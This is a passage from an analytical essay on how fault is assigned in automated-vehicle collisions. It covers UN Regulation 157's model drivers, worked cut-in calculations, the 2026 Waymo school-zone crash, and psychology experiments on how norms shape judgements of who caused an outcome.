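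In *Yielding behaviour and interaction at bicycle crossings*, researchers watched 25 Swedish crossings for six hours each. Even where signs and markings required drivers to yield to cyclists, 30 per cent did not, and fewer yielded where cars were faster. Because most drivers yielded, a baseline that follows the majority would agree with the law overall. But if fewer than half yielded at a fast crossing, the same baseline would take priority away from cyclists where a collision would hurt them most.

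In a survey that LSE (2016) describes, 88 per cent of respondents believed in unwritten rules about how to behave towards other drivers. One example is letting another car merge in slow traffic, which the merging driver might expect and ought to acknowledge with a gesture of thanks. People don't usually thank someone for doing what the law requires, which suggests that a driver can predict the favour without having a claim to it.

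### A cyclist and a double yellow line

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, asked 18 experts about a conflict between a rule and a habit. An automated car comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. A double yellow line forbids crossing into the opposite lane, which is currently empty, and no safe passing zone is in sight. The passenger has a meeting to get to.

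The only expert who said outright that the car *should* stay behind the cyclist was also the only one with a background in automated vehicle law. At least six gave reasons why it should overtake. They argued that a car that stays behind holds up traffic and annoys its passengers, and that cyclists find it stressful to be followed closely. Some experts thought staying behind was safer because it avoided a risky manoeuvre, while others thought it created risk by disrupting traffic.

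Who is in the way here also depends on the default. If the default is to overtake the cyclist, the automated car constrains the drivers queuing behind it. If it is to obey the line, the car has done what it should, and the delay comes from the cyclist's speed and the road markings. An oncoming driver who has to brake for an overtaking car would blame that car for crossing the line.

Suryana and colleagues draw three guidelines from the interviews. The car should put safety first. It may act pragmatically where strict compliance gets in the way of comfort, efficiency or the environment, provided it stays fully safe. It should obey the law by default, with limited exceptions when the law conflicts with something more important. The guidelines leave the hardest judgement open because they don't define "fully safe", and an opposite lane that is empty now may not be in five seconds.

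The interviews are better evidence of the reasons people give than of how many experts hold each view. The researchers recruited through their own networks and referrals. They asked what the road users *would* do next, and some experts volunteered opinions about what the car *should* do. One expert believed British law allows overtaking a cyclist travelling below 10 mph, so some of the disagreement was about what the rule is.

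One expert wanted automated cars to obey the law at roundabouts where human drivers routinely ignore it, but to match the speed of surrounding traffic when keeping to the posted limit would be riskier. These positions are compatible if the test is safety, but they are hard to reconcile with a general preference for either rules or habits.

### Copying a habit and counting on one

Predictability is the best argument for following custom. Other drivers plan around what cars usually do, which is why they keep running into Koopman's imagined robotaxi. By early 2016, Google's cars had been in nearly a dozen collisions with other drivers around Mountain View, and in most of them the other driver hit the Google car from behind. This fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because rear-end crashes are also common among human drivers and the figures don't show why the Google cars had slowed down.

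Written rules are predictable in another way, because strangers can look them up and drivers with different habits can follow the same ones. When an automated car breaks a rule on purpose, other people, such as a pedestrian watching it roll towards a stop line, can't easily tell whether it has detected them and determined that the way is clear or has failed to detect them.

A company that copies a habit can also spread it. Suppose one driver in five rolls through a certain stop sign when the junction is empty. If automated cars come to make up half of the traffic and always do the same, the share rises to 60 per cent without any human changing their behaviour, and rolling through becomes the usual practice. Traffic recordings used to train the next system will then contain even more examples of it. Several of the experts wanted cars to adapt to local customs, but doing so without first asking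 whether a custom is safe could spread a dangerous one.

Local customs also differ in whose priority they affect. A driver who lets someone merge gives up their own turn, and an automated car can usually copy this at little risk, as long as it doesn't brake sharply in front of the cars behind it. A driver who rolls through a stop sign or noses into a gap may be taking someone else's turn, so copying these habits needs a much better justification. An automated car can allow for these habits in other drivers without adopting them, for example by slowing down for a driver who seems unlikely to stop.

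Relying on another driver's courtesy is riskier than offering it. The principle of reliance lets road users assume that others will obey the rules, but generally not that others will let them in. Google's car had even less basis for its move because the bus had not slowed down or shown any other sign of giving way. Waiting for the bus to pass would have delayed the car by a few seconds. In unbroken traffic, the wait could be much longer, and the car might have to edge out slowly enough that the next driver could refuse to let it in.

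## The careful human driver as the baseline

Investigators can also compare an automated car with a careful human driver. They do this by simulating a human driver, called a model driver, with a specified reaction time and braking. They put the model driver in the automated car's place in a recorded or imagined conflict and let everyone else move as before. If the model driver avoids the collision, the collision counts as avoidable and the automated car should have avoided it too. Otherwise, it counts as unavoidable by human standards.

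This is the counterfactual test again, with the model driver's response as the default move. The answer depends on how quickly the model driver reacts, how hard it brakes, and when it takes over. If it takes over before the danger appears, it may already have slowed down by then, instead of only being able to react.

### Two model drivers for the motorway

UN Regulation 157 sets the conditions for approving automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car along a motorway without constant human supervision. It came into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty register. An annex covers three kinds of conflict. In a cut-in, a car from the next lane suddenly moves in front of the automated car. In a cut-out, the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower or stationary vehicle. In the third, the car ahead brakes hard.

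UNECE, the UN commission behind the regulation, classifies these conflicts as preventable if a "competent and careful human driver" would avoid a collision in simulation, and unpreventable otherwise. The annex provides two models of such a driver as guidance. According to the annex, an automated car may be able to prevent some collisions that a human could not.

Model 1 reacts only to emergencies, while Model 2 can brake gently before one develops. Model 2 is a version of the Fuzzy Safety Model, which Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022) at the European Commission's research centre proposed in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*.

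| In a cut-in | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the other car | 0.4 s after it strays more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane | As soon as its sideways movement threatens to bring it into the way |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Brakes if | The time to collision is under 2 s | The gap is shorter than a calculated safe distance |
| Braking | 7.6 m/s² | Up to 4 m/s² at first, up to 6 m/s² if a collision is close |
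| Time to reach full braking | 0.6 s | About 0.5 s |

The time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed. Model 2 uses the delay from Mattas and colleagues' simulations and the braking limits that Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) give in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*. Mattas and colleagues set the gentler limit at 3 m/s².

Model 2 is "fuzzy" because it rates danger on a scale from 0 to 1. Let *u* be the automated car's speed, *w* the other car's speed and *τ* the delay. Let *b*<sub>c</sub> be comfortable braking, *b*<sub>m</sub> the automated car's hardest braking and *b*<sub>o</sub> the other car's hardest braking. The model calculates two distances:

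safe: *uτ* + *u*²/(2*b*<sub>c</sub>) − *w*²/(2*b*<sub>o</sub>) + 2 m

unsafe: *uτ* + *u*²/(2*b*<sub>m</sub>) − *w*²/(2*b*<sub>o</sub>)

The model first subtracts a 2-metre margin from the gap. The *proactive* score is 0 if the remaining gap is longer than the safe distance and 1 if it is shorter than the unsafe distance. Between those distances, the score rises linearly as the gap shrinks. A second, *critical* score, *C*, is calculated similarly but assumes that the other car holds its speed, so it stays at zero until a collision is close. While *C* is zero, the car brakes at the proactive score times *b*<sub>c</sub>. Once *C* is above zero, the car brakes at *b*<sub>c</sub> + *C*(*b*<sub>m</sub> − *b*<sub>c</sub>).

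### One cut-in, two verdicts

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), and a car in the next lane is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h). When the slower car is 22 metres ahead, it starts to drift towards the automated car's lane at 1 m/s. The sides of the two cars are 1.6 metres apart, so the slower car enters the automated car's path after 1.6 seconds. Meanwhile, the gap between them shrinks by 10 metres every second.

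Under model 1, the slower car leaves its normal wandering zone after 0.375 seconds. The careful driver then needs 0.4 seconds to recognize the risk and 0.75 seconds to move to the brake, for a total of about 1.5 seconds. Under model 2, the sideways movement counts as a risk from the start, so only the 0.75-second delay applies.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Braking begins after | 1.5 s | 0.75 s |
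| Gap at that moment | 6.8 m | 14.5 m |
| Distance needed to match the other car's speed | 9.5 m | 10.7 m at full braking |
| Result | Collision, closing at about 23 km/h | No collision |

Model 1 brakes harder but too late. If an automated car hit the other car here, the collision would be unpreventable under model 1 but preventable under model 2. At these speeds, the two models give different results for any starting gap between about 19 and 24 metres.

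The regulation's main text has a third test, which Mattas and colleagues also examined. It applies when the other car is 0.3 metres over the lane line and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The automated car must then avoid a collision if the time to collision is longer than

(closing speed)/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

If the line is midway between the two cars, the slower car gets 0.3 metres past it after 1.1 seconds. The time to collision is then 1.1 seconds and the limit is 1.18 seconds, so the automated car is not required to avoid the collision. If the slower car had started one metre farther ahead, the automated car would have been required to avoid it.

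Even model 1 has more than one version. In UNECE's version, the driver recognizes the risk after the other car has moved sideways for 0.4 seconds. In the version by Mattas and colleagues, the driver recognizes it after the car has moved 0.72 metres sideways. The two agree if the car moves sideways at 1.8 m/s. At 0.5 m/s, the car takes 1.44 seconds to move 0.72 metres, so the driver brakes about a second later than in UNECE's version. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by about 10 metres in that time.

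### Reacting or anticipating

Mattas and colleagues compared the three tests and a driver following Mobileye's RSS rules in simulated cut-ins with gaps of up to 120 metres and speeds of up to 130 km/h. The automated car was excused in similar cases under model 1 and the main-text rule. Model 2 and RSS avoided more of the collisions where the other car started far ahead and drifted over slowly, because both could start braking before the situation became an emergency. RSS needed slightly less room than model 2 because it always brakes fully.

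RSS did worse than the others in one group of cases. The other car was close ahead, much slower and drifting over gently. If the automated car had held its speed, it would have narrowly passed the other car before their paths met. RSS made it brake, and the two collided, so constant velocity was the better default here. Model 2 includes a check for this.

Mattas and colleagues prefer an anticipating model mainly because people anticipate too. They illustrate this with three cut-ins from drone recordings of German motorways, in which the driver behind began slowing gently before the other car reached the lane line. These examples show that some drivers anticipate, but not how often a careful driver does so. They also say that a perfect deterministic model of a careful driver can't exist, because people drive differently in different conditions.

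The regulation already takes some earlier conduct into account. For cut-outs and sudden braking, it assumes that the model driver was keeping a two-second gap, which is 33 metres at 60 km/h. If the car ahead then brakes at 1 g (9.8 m/s²), model 1 needs about 28 metres to avoid hitting it. The same driver would have crashed with a gap of 1.5 seconds, or 25 metres. If an automated car was following too closely, it is therefore no excuse that no human could have reacted in time. In a cut-in, however, the other driver determines the gap, so model 1 includes no comparable precaution.

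### Model drivers against real ones

Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 near-crashes in which another car cut in and the driver braked in time to avoid a collision. The cases came from a US study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers over two years. The team reconstructed both cars' movements from video and radar and removed the driver's braking so that the car held its speed. Each model then determined when and how hard the car braked, while the other car followed its recorded path.

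| | Human drivers | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median start of braking, compared with the human | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Braked while the other car was wholly in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |
| Collisions | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Model 1 braked in 34 of the 38 cases, so the figures for its braking cover only those. None of the other four ended in a crash. Without braking, 24 of the 38 cases would have ended in a collision. The real drivers prevented all 24, and model 1 prevented all but three. In those three, the other car moved sideways quickly. Model 1 takes the same time to react however sharply a car swerves, whereas people seem to react sooner when a situation is more urgent.

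The human drivers had no crashes partly because Olleja and colleagues used only near-crashes. This probably matters little, since just three of the 685 events they started from were crashes. They also left out events where distraction played a part, which favours the humans. But two thirds of the drivers were under 35, and the researchers think the sample was closer to average or even slightly worse drivers than to careful ones. If so, a careful model driver should have done at least as well as these drivers, and model 1 did not.

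Model 2 has the opposite problem and sometimes brakes too early. In five cases it braked more than two seconds before the human did, and in one it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. Suppose a car drifts slightly within its lane, straightens up and then swerves across a second later. Model 2 may avoid the crash because it has already slowed down for the drift, while a careful person would have ignored the drift and had no time to react to the swerve. The crash would then count as preventable even though a careful person would not have avoided it.

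Automated cars are therefore excused under model 1 for some crashes that ordinary drivers avoid, while under model 2 they may be held responsible for some that careful drivers would have had. Olleja and colleagues want automated cars to brake neither later nor earlier than a properly tested model driver. Although braking early usually gives everyone more time, a car that often brakes for harmless drifting could surprise the drivers behind it, as Koopman's imagined robotaxi did.

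How the cut-in is described also matters. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) points out that Regulation 157 reduces each conflict to a few parameters without examining that choice, and compares how the model drivers perform in recorded conflicts and in the simplified versions. For example, a simplified version that gives a car one smooth sideways movement leaves out the earlier drift that would have made model 2 brake.

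### The standard outside the motorway

Regulation 157 covers lane keeping on motorways, which is only a small part of driving. The UN also has a more general regulation for vehicles with automated driving systems. Under GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026), Regulation 157 would no longer apply to a lane-keeping system already approved under the general regulation. The two model drivers in Regulation 157 would then matter only for systems approved under that regulation.

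Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses almost the same words in a different order. It requires the government to write safety principles designed to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. In June 2025, the government planned to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (2024) is one attempt to make this standard testable.

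The phrase "careful human driver" can cover more than reaction time. Competent drivers brake promptly, but careful ones also slow down where children are likely to run out. A crash in California raised the question of whether a model driver should do both.

### A child outside a school

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its preliminary findings in March. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the Waymo had just dropped off a passenger outside the school and turned left onto 24th Street. In the opposite lane, five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign. The girl got out of the fifth, passed in front of it and crossed quickly behind a large SUV. The Waymo, travelling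 at 17 mph (27 km/h), braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) adds that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before it hit her. The company says its "peer-reviewed model" predicts that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h). It presents the difference as evidence of its system's safety benefit.

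The lower impact speed is better for the girl, if the figures are right. The NTSB's preliminary findings confirm the 17 mph but give no speed at impact. Waymo's crash report to the regulator, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), gives 6 mph, but that figure also comes from Waymo. The 14 mph is even harder to check. Soon after the crash, Wessling (2026) pointed out in *NHTSA to investigate Waymo after an AV hit a child* that Waymo had not released any video.

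NHTSA, which can order recalls, opened an investigation on 28 January into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school during drop-off, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2026). NHTSA describes the SUV as double-parked too, but according to the NTSB it was standing in the queue. The investigation also covers how Waymo's cars are meant to behave around schools and whether they keep to posted speed limits.

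Waymo compared what its car did after the girl appeared with what a person would have done, but NHTSA wants to know whether the car should have been going more slowly before she appeared.

### Which speed limit applied

Reports disagree about whether the car was speeding. Newton, in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, argues that it was probably over the limit moments before the crash, because it was going about 17 mph and school zones have a limit of 15. The NTSB puts the crash in a school zone with a limit of 25 mph, about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a 15 mph zone, so the car was under the limit at the point of impact.

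Newton's suspicion is about the stretch just before that. If the car had held 17 mph from the slower zone, it would have left that zone 2 mph over the limit. But it had recently turned a corner and may still have been speeding up. At a gentle 1 m/s², it would have needed about 6.5 metres to get from 15 to 17 mph. Slowing to 6 mph at 7 m/s² takes another 3.6 metres. The total is about 10 metres, which is less than the 12 available, so the car could have left the slower zone at 15 mph or less. The speeds recorded in the car would show whether it did.

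If the speed limit is the default, the car's speed was acceptable at the point of impact, though it may have been slightly too high just before. A careful driver may stay below both limits when parents' cars are queuing near a school.

### Eyes always on the conflict

The description in Waymo's statement fits NIEON, a reference driver that Waymo's researchers developed, though the statement doesn't name the model. The name stands for a driver who is "non-impaired" with "eyes always on the conflict". This driver is not drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so NIEON is a stricter standard than the average driver.

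NIEON's reaction time varies with the situation because the researchers base it on surprise. A driver expects, for example, that an empty gap between two queuing cars will stay empty, and the reaction begins to build when the scene starts to contradict that expectation. The driver responds quickly if the evidence is clear at once, and more slowly if it builds up gradually. This avoids one fault that Olleja and colleagues found in model 1, whose delay is always the same.

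But NIEON models how people respond to a conflict, not how they approach a place where one might arise. Waymo's figure is for an attentive driver "in this same situation", which appears to mean a driver who is already in the same position and going the same 17 mph when the girl emerges. Her path is also the same, so only the timing and strength of the driver's response differ. The model driver therefore starts at the speed that NHTSA is questioning.

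A simple calculation with assumed values shows how much this matters. Suppose the driver first sees the girl from 7.4 metres away, reacts after 0.8 seconds and then brakes at 7 m/s². At 17 mph, or 7.6 m/s, the car covers 6.1 metres before braking begins. That leaves 1.3 metres, and the speed at impact is

√(7.6² − 2 × 7 × 1.3) ≈ 6.3 m/s

or about 14 mph, the same as Waymo's figure. At 10 mph, the car covers 3.6 metres before braking and needs 1.4 metres to stop. It comes to rest more than 2 metres short of her.

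With the same sight distance and braking, a driver who hits her at 6 mph must have reacted in about half a second. The next table gives the results for both reaction times at other approach speeds.

| Approach speed | Reacts in 0.8 s | Reacts in 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| 15 mph | Hits her at 9 mph | Stops in time |
| 17 mph | Hits her at 14 mph | Hits her at 6 mph |
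| 20 mph | Hits her at 20 mph | Hits her at 14 mph |
| 25 mph | Hits her at 25 mph | Hits her at 22 mph |

On these assumptions, the quicker reaction offsets about 3 mph of approach speed. A car that reacts in half a second and arrives at 20 mph hits the girl as hard as an attentive human driver who arrives at 17 mph. At 15 mph, the limit in the zone that had just ended, the quicker car would not have hit her.

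Other combinations of sight distance, reaction time and braking would also produce Waymo's two figures, so the table can't show what would have happened at 15 mph. It also keeps the distance fixed at 7.4 metres. A car that had driven more slowly all the way from the corner would have been farther back when the girl stepped out, and she might have crossed before it arrived. Counting that effect would make the slower approach look even safer, but partly because of lucky timing. The German court in Hamm excluded such luck by comparing speeds only from the moment the danger began, and the fixed distance in the table does the same.

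### Choosing the careful driver's speed

How we judge the Waymo depends on which human driver we compare it with. An attentive driver who arrives at 17 mph does worse than the Waymo, and a typical driver might do worse still. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, a researcher observes that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, while many people drive too fast in school zones and would have hit the girl harder. On the assumptions above, a careful driver who had slowed to 10 mph on seeing the queue and the crossing guard would not have hit her.

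| Default for the approach | Default for the reaction | Collision with the girl |
|---|---|---|
| Same 17 mph | Attentive human | Unavoidable; the Waymo did better |
| Faster, as many people drive | Attentive human | Unavoidable; the Waymo did much better |
| 10 mph because of the school traffic | Attentive human | Avoidable; the Waymo approached too fast |

Waymo's claim and a finding against the company could therefore both be correct, because its car may have reacted better than any attentive person and still have been going too fast for the place. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) similarly says that the crash suggests an AI would react faster than a person, but that the comparison is "not that simple".

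The case for including the approach speed is that slowing down early is much of what careful drivers do. A model driver without this habit is as attentive as a careful person but doesn't anticipate hazards. Leaving it out also favors the automated car in comparisons, because the model human then arrives at whatever speed the company chose for the car. If the Waymo had arrived at 25 mph, so would the model human, and the car would again have done better in the comparison, though both would have hit the girl at more than 20 mph.

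The objection to this baseline is that nobody has a good figure for the careful driver's approach speed. Researchers can measure reaction times in many conflicts and test a model against them, but the right speed past a line of cars depends partly on a judgement about how much delay people should accept to protect a child who will probably not appear. After a crash, people are also tempted to choose whatever speed would have prevented it. Austrian courts expect almost walking pace from a driver who approaches children walking at the roadside, and Mobileye's rule for hidden pedestrians can require about 6 km/h, speeds that few drivers in Santa Monica would consider normal.

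Even so, leaving the speed out is itself a judgement, because it means accepting whatever speed the car had. Driving more slowly near a school at drop-off also adds little time. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover 100 metres at 17 mph and 22 seconds at 10 mph. Regulators could reduce the risk of hindsight by setting the model driver's approach speed in advance for a few recognizable situations, much as Regulation 157 sets a two-second gap. They could start from recordings of how people drive outside schools, but they would have to select the careful drivers, since an average would include those who speed.

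The question remains despite the girl's own conduct. In a preliminary statement reported in the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*, police said she had crossed away from an available crosswalk and its crossing guard. If her default was to use the crosswalk, she departed from it and, by the ordinary counterfactual test, also caused the collision. But drivers near a school have good reason to expect some children to do this. Austrian law explicitly does not allow drivers to rely on children to follow the rules.

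NHTSA has since asked Waymo for more information about the approach. Its questions, reproduced in Waymo's reply, cover how the company identifies and maps school zones, how it determines their speed limits, and how its cars detect children and groups of children. The agency also asked for video from the 30 seconds before each collision and for the paths the car had planned. This evidence could show whether the car had accounted for the children and the queue when it reached 17 mph, or was simply speeding up after the corner. In September 2026, the NTSB still listed every aspect of the crash as under investigation.

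## Experiments on whom people call the cause

Engineers and regulators can set a baseline before they judge a crash, but most other people hear what happened and name a cause without being told what to compare it with. Psychologists have tested whether these judgments change when the events stay the same but the rules, or the reasons for breaking them, differ.

### A speeding driver with something to hide

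In *Culpable Causation*, Alicke (1992) gave 174 psychology students a story about John, who was driving home at about 40 mph in a 30 mph zone and hit another car at a junction. Half of the students read that John was hurrying to hide an anniversary present from his parents, and the rest read that he was hurrying to hide a vial of cocaine. Each story also included one other cause: oil on the road, a branch covering John's stop sign, or another driver who ran a stop sign. The students then wrote what they thought was the primary cause of the accident.

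| Further cause | Named John when he was hiding a present | Named John when he was hiding cocaine |
|---|---|---|
| Oil on the road | 19 of 29 | 28 of 29 |
| Branch over the stop sign | 16 of 29 | 24 of 29 |
| Other driver ran a stop sign | 8 of 29 | 17 of 29 |

In the last row, John's motive changed the majority's answer. The students also rated how much John was the cause on a scale from 0 to 10, averaging 5.70 with the present and 6.50 with the cocaine. FeAR and RSS would treat the two cases alike because the driving and the speed limit were the same.

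Whether another driver had run a stop sign made a bigger difference to the ratings. John's average rating was 3.87 when one had, but more than 7 with the oil or the branch. This looks like the effect of a priority rule, but the cases also differ in whether the other cause was a person or a thing.

Alicke explains the motive result using the philosopher Joel Feinberg's three ways of choosing one cause among many. People may look for the unusual condition that explains the event, the one they could control, or the one that reflects badly on somebody. Alicke thinks the students wanted to blame the worse person for the crash, and that this shaped their judgment of what caused it.

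### The professor and the pens

Knobe and Fraser (2008) found a similar pattern in a case with much less at stake, which Hitchcock and Knobe discuss in *Cause and Norm*. A receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are not, but both do. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. She would have had one if either of them had left a pen. Yet on a scale from 1 to 7, people gave an average of 5.2 to the statement that the professor caused the problem and 2.8 to the same statement about the assistant.

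*Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) reports Sytsma, Livengood and Rose's later version of the pen experiment. When only assistants were allowed to take pens, the professor scored 4.05 and the assistant 2.51. When professors could take them too, the professor's score fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53, even though the assistant still did the same thing and was still allowed to.

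In many such stories, the action that breaks a rule is also the unusual one, so cases where custom and rule conflict are especially useful. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) describes an experiment by Roxborough and Cumby in which assistants were allowed to take pens but never did, while professors were forbidden to but always did. People still tended to name the professor as the cause. If this carries over to traffic, people will tend to name a driver who rolls through a stop sign and hits someone as the cause, even when most drivers roll through that sign. However, traffic is very different from taking pens, and drivers may care less about a rule they break themselves.

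People who disagree about the rule also disagree about the cause. Using stories about abortion and euthanasia, Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong (2008) found that people with opposite moral views gave opposite causal judgements.

### How one person's fault reduces another's share

In *Carter v. Towne* (1870), a seller sold gunpowder to a child. The child's mother and aunt hid it where they knew the child could reach it, and the child was hurt. The court held that the seller was not the cause of the injury because the women had been negligent. In *Causal Superseding*, Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues tested whether ordinary people reason this way.

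In one experiment, Suzy and Billy both arrive at an office at 9 a.m. and set off a motion detector. Suzy's boss has told her to come. In one version the boss has also told Billy to come, and in another he has told Billy to stay away. The detector's rule varies too. In some versions it goes off only if more than one person is in the room, and in others it goes off as soon as anyone is. Another experiment used an unlikely event instead of a broken instruction. In one version Alex wins a game only if he flips heads and rolls high enough with two dice, and in another he wins if he does either. The roll he needs is sometimes easy to get and sometimes very hard.

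Kominsky and colleagues asked about Suzy and the coin, which never changed. Icard and colleagues later asked about the person or event that changed, using four stories about broken rules and four about unlikely events. All ratings below are on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What people rated | Outcome needs both | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Suzy, when Billy obeys → disobeys | 4.11 → 2.46 | 4.62 → 4.53 |
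| The coin, when the dice roll is likely → unlikely | 5.19 → 2.88 | 4.27 → 4.46 |
| A person who obeys → breaks a rule | 3.37 → 5.61 | 4.18 → 3.25 |
| An event that is likely → unlikely | 4.58 → 5.58 | 4.67 → 3.89 |

Broken rules and rare events affect causal ratings in the same way. When the outcome needs both contributions, people rate the abnormal one as more of a cause and the normal one as less. When either contribution is enough, they rate the abnormal one as less of a cause, and the normal one's rating doesn't change. In that case, people rate a rule-breaker as *less* of a cause than someone who did the same thing with permission.

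A collision between two crossing cars belongs in the middle column because it would not have happened without both cars. Suppose instead that two parked vans, one legal and one illegal, each block a cycle lane completely. Either van alone would force the cyclist to swerve into traffic, so the swerve is overdetermined. The results suggest that people would call the illegal van less of a cause than they would if it were parked legally.

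Kominsky and colleagues attribute Suzy's lower rating to how easily her arrival could have failed to set off the detector. It succeeded only because Billy was there against instructions, and people readily imagine him obeying. If one person is enough to trigger the detector, Suzy's arrival sets it off whether or not Billy obeys. Their explanation also accounts for why worse conduct by Billy doesn't always lower her rating, which it would if people were dividing up a fixed amount of causation.

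### Which alternatives come to mind

Hitchcock and Knobe had already argued that norms affect causal judgements by making some alternatives seem more relevant than others. When something abnormal happens, people tend to imagine something more normal in its place. They seldom do the reverse, even if that would also have changed the outcome.

Kahneman and Tversky illustrated the habit with an older traffic story about a Mr Jones, who died on his way home from work when a drugged teenager drove a truck through a red light. Some people read that Jones had left work early, and others that he had taken a scenic route. When asked to complete his family's thoughts beginning "if only", the first group tended to write "he had left at his regular time" and the second "he had taken his regular route". People can have these thoughts without blaming Jones. The thoughts are also a poor guide to the cause,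 since most people would presumably say the truck driver caused the crash.

Hitchcock and Knobe think the habit is useful because it directs attention to what people should change. A student who failed a test would have avoided failing if they had drunk less the night before, or if a lion had eaten the teacher, but only the first is worth considering. Similarly, a town could prevent collisions at a give-way line by getting everyone on the main road to stop at every side road, but getting side-road drivers to obey the line would prevent them without disturbing the rest of the traffic.

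### Ranking possible worlds at a junction

Halpern and Hitchcock turned this idea into a formal definition. They start with a causal model, which is a list of variables with equations for how they depend on one another. For two cars at a junction, let *B* be 1 if a blue car enters from the side road and 0 if it waits. Let *Y* be 1 if a yellow car on the main road drives on and 0 if it stops, and let *K* be 1 if they collide. Then

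*K* = min(*B*, *Y*)

so there is a collision only if both cars go. This is the same structure as in the pen story. In the actual world, written in the order (*B*, *Y*, *K*), the values are (1, 1, 1).

A *witness* is a possible world that shows a car made a difference. The witness for the blue car is (0, 1, 0), where it waits and the yellow car passes safely. The witness for the yellow car is (1, 0, 0), where the yellow car stops for the blue one. Both witnesses count under an ordinary counterfactual test, so both cars are causes.

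Halpern and Hitchcock add a ranking of worlds by how normal they are. As a rough guide, one world is more normal than another if at least one variable has a more typical value in it and none has a less typical one. A witness counts only if its world is at least as normal as the actual one. If several causes pass this test, the one with the most normal witness is the best cause. The default moves determine the ranking:

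| Default moves | World where blue waits | World where yellow stops | Cause of the collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue waits, yellow drives on | More normal than the actual world | Less normal | Blue car only |
| Blue drives on, yellow stops | Less normal | More normal | Yellow car only |
| Both stop | More normal | More normal | Both, with neither ranked higher |
| Both drive on | Less normal | Less normal | Neither |

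When the side road has a give-way line, the first row applies and the blue car ranks as the cause. The yellow car does not count as a cause, because its witness replaces a normal move with an abnormal one. If stopping for an intruder were as normal as driving on, the yellow car would also be a cause, but a lesser one.

In the last row, as in FeAR with a constant-velocity baseline, two cars can collide without either counting as a cause. The definition can formally handle inconsistent default moves, but its result is then useless for finding out what went wrong.

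The ranking doesn't alter the equation. Two witnesses can agree that the crash wouldn't have happened if the yellow car had stopped, and still disagree about whether the yellow car caused it. Halpern and Hitchcock accept that causation in this sense depends partly on values and context. They still think some answers are better than others, because a lawyer who says that a defendant caused some harm has to argue for the defaults behind the claim.

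They also point out that one must be able to identify the norm before judging the cause. A rule against taking pens passes this test, but a rule against causing problems doesn't, because nobody can tell whether the professor broke it without first deciding what the professor caused. Some traffic rules nearly fail too. The Vienna Convention forbids a yielding driver to force others to brake abruptly, so one must decide who forced whom before one can tell whether the driver broke the rule. A rule against crossing a line while someone is coming avoids this problem.

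Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern also use defaults in their account of harm. Roughly, an act harms someone only if it causes an outcome worse for them than a default level of well-being. Suppose a driver closes a gap and leaves another driver waiting at a side road. The waiting driver is worse off than if the first had let them in, but on this account the first driver has harmed them only if the default includes being let in.

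### From a ranking to a number

A ranking can't express how much more of a cause one car is than another. Icard and colleagues therefore suppose that people imagine a few alternative scenes, in which normal events come up more often than abnormal ones. If the event in question is missing from an imagined scene, people check whether the outcome disappears. If the event is present, they check whether the outcome still follows when other circumstances vary. Let *p* be how often the event comes up and *q* how often the other contribution does. The strength of the cause is then

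- (1 − *p*) + *pq* if the outcome needs both
- *p* if either is enough.

Suppose people imagine the blue car entering against its give-way line in 10% of scenes and the yellow car driving on in 90%. The blue car's causal strength is 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.99, and the yellow car's is 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19. If there is no rule and people imagine each action in half of the scenes, both cars have a strength of 0.75. The yellow car does the same thing in both cases, but it is a much stronger cause when the blue car has no duty to wait.

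The second formula predicted that people would rate a rule-breaker as less of a cause when either person's act alone is enough to produce the outcome. Icard and colleagues derived this prediction before testing it, and as far as they knew, nobody had reported the effect before, so the result supports the formula more strongly than a fit to old results would. Knobe and Icard later tested further predictions with 1,008 participants. The data supported the prediction that breaking a rule raises a person's rating more when the other person has broken one too. At a junction, speeding should therefore raise the main-road driver's rating more if the side-road driver has also ignored a sign.

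The formula predicts the direction of an effect better than its size. With *q* at 0.9, lowering *p* from 0.9 to 0.1 raises the strength only from 0.91 to 0.99, whereas people's average rating of the rule-breaker rose by more than two points on a seven-point scale. Other values would fit better, but nobody has measured how often people imagine a driver ignoring a give-way line.

### Are people reporting blame?

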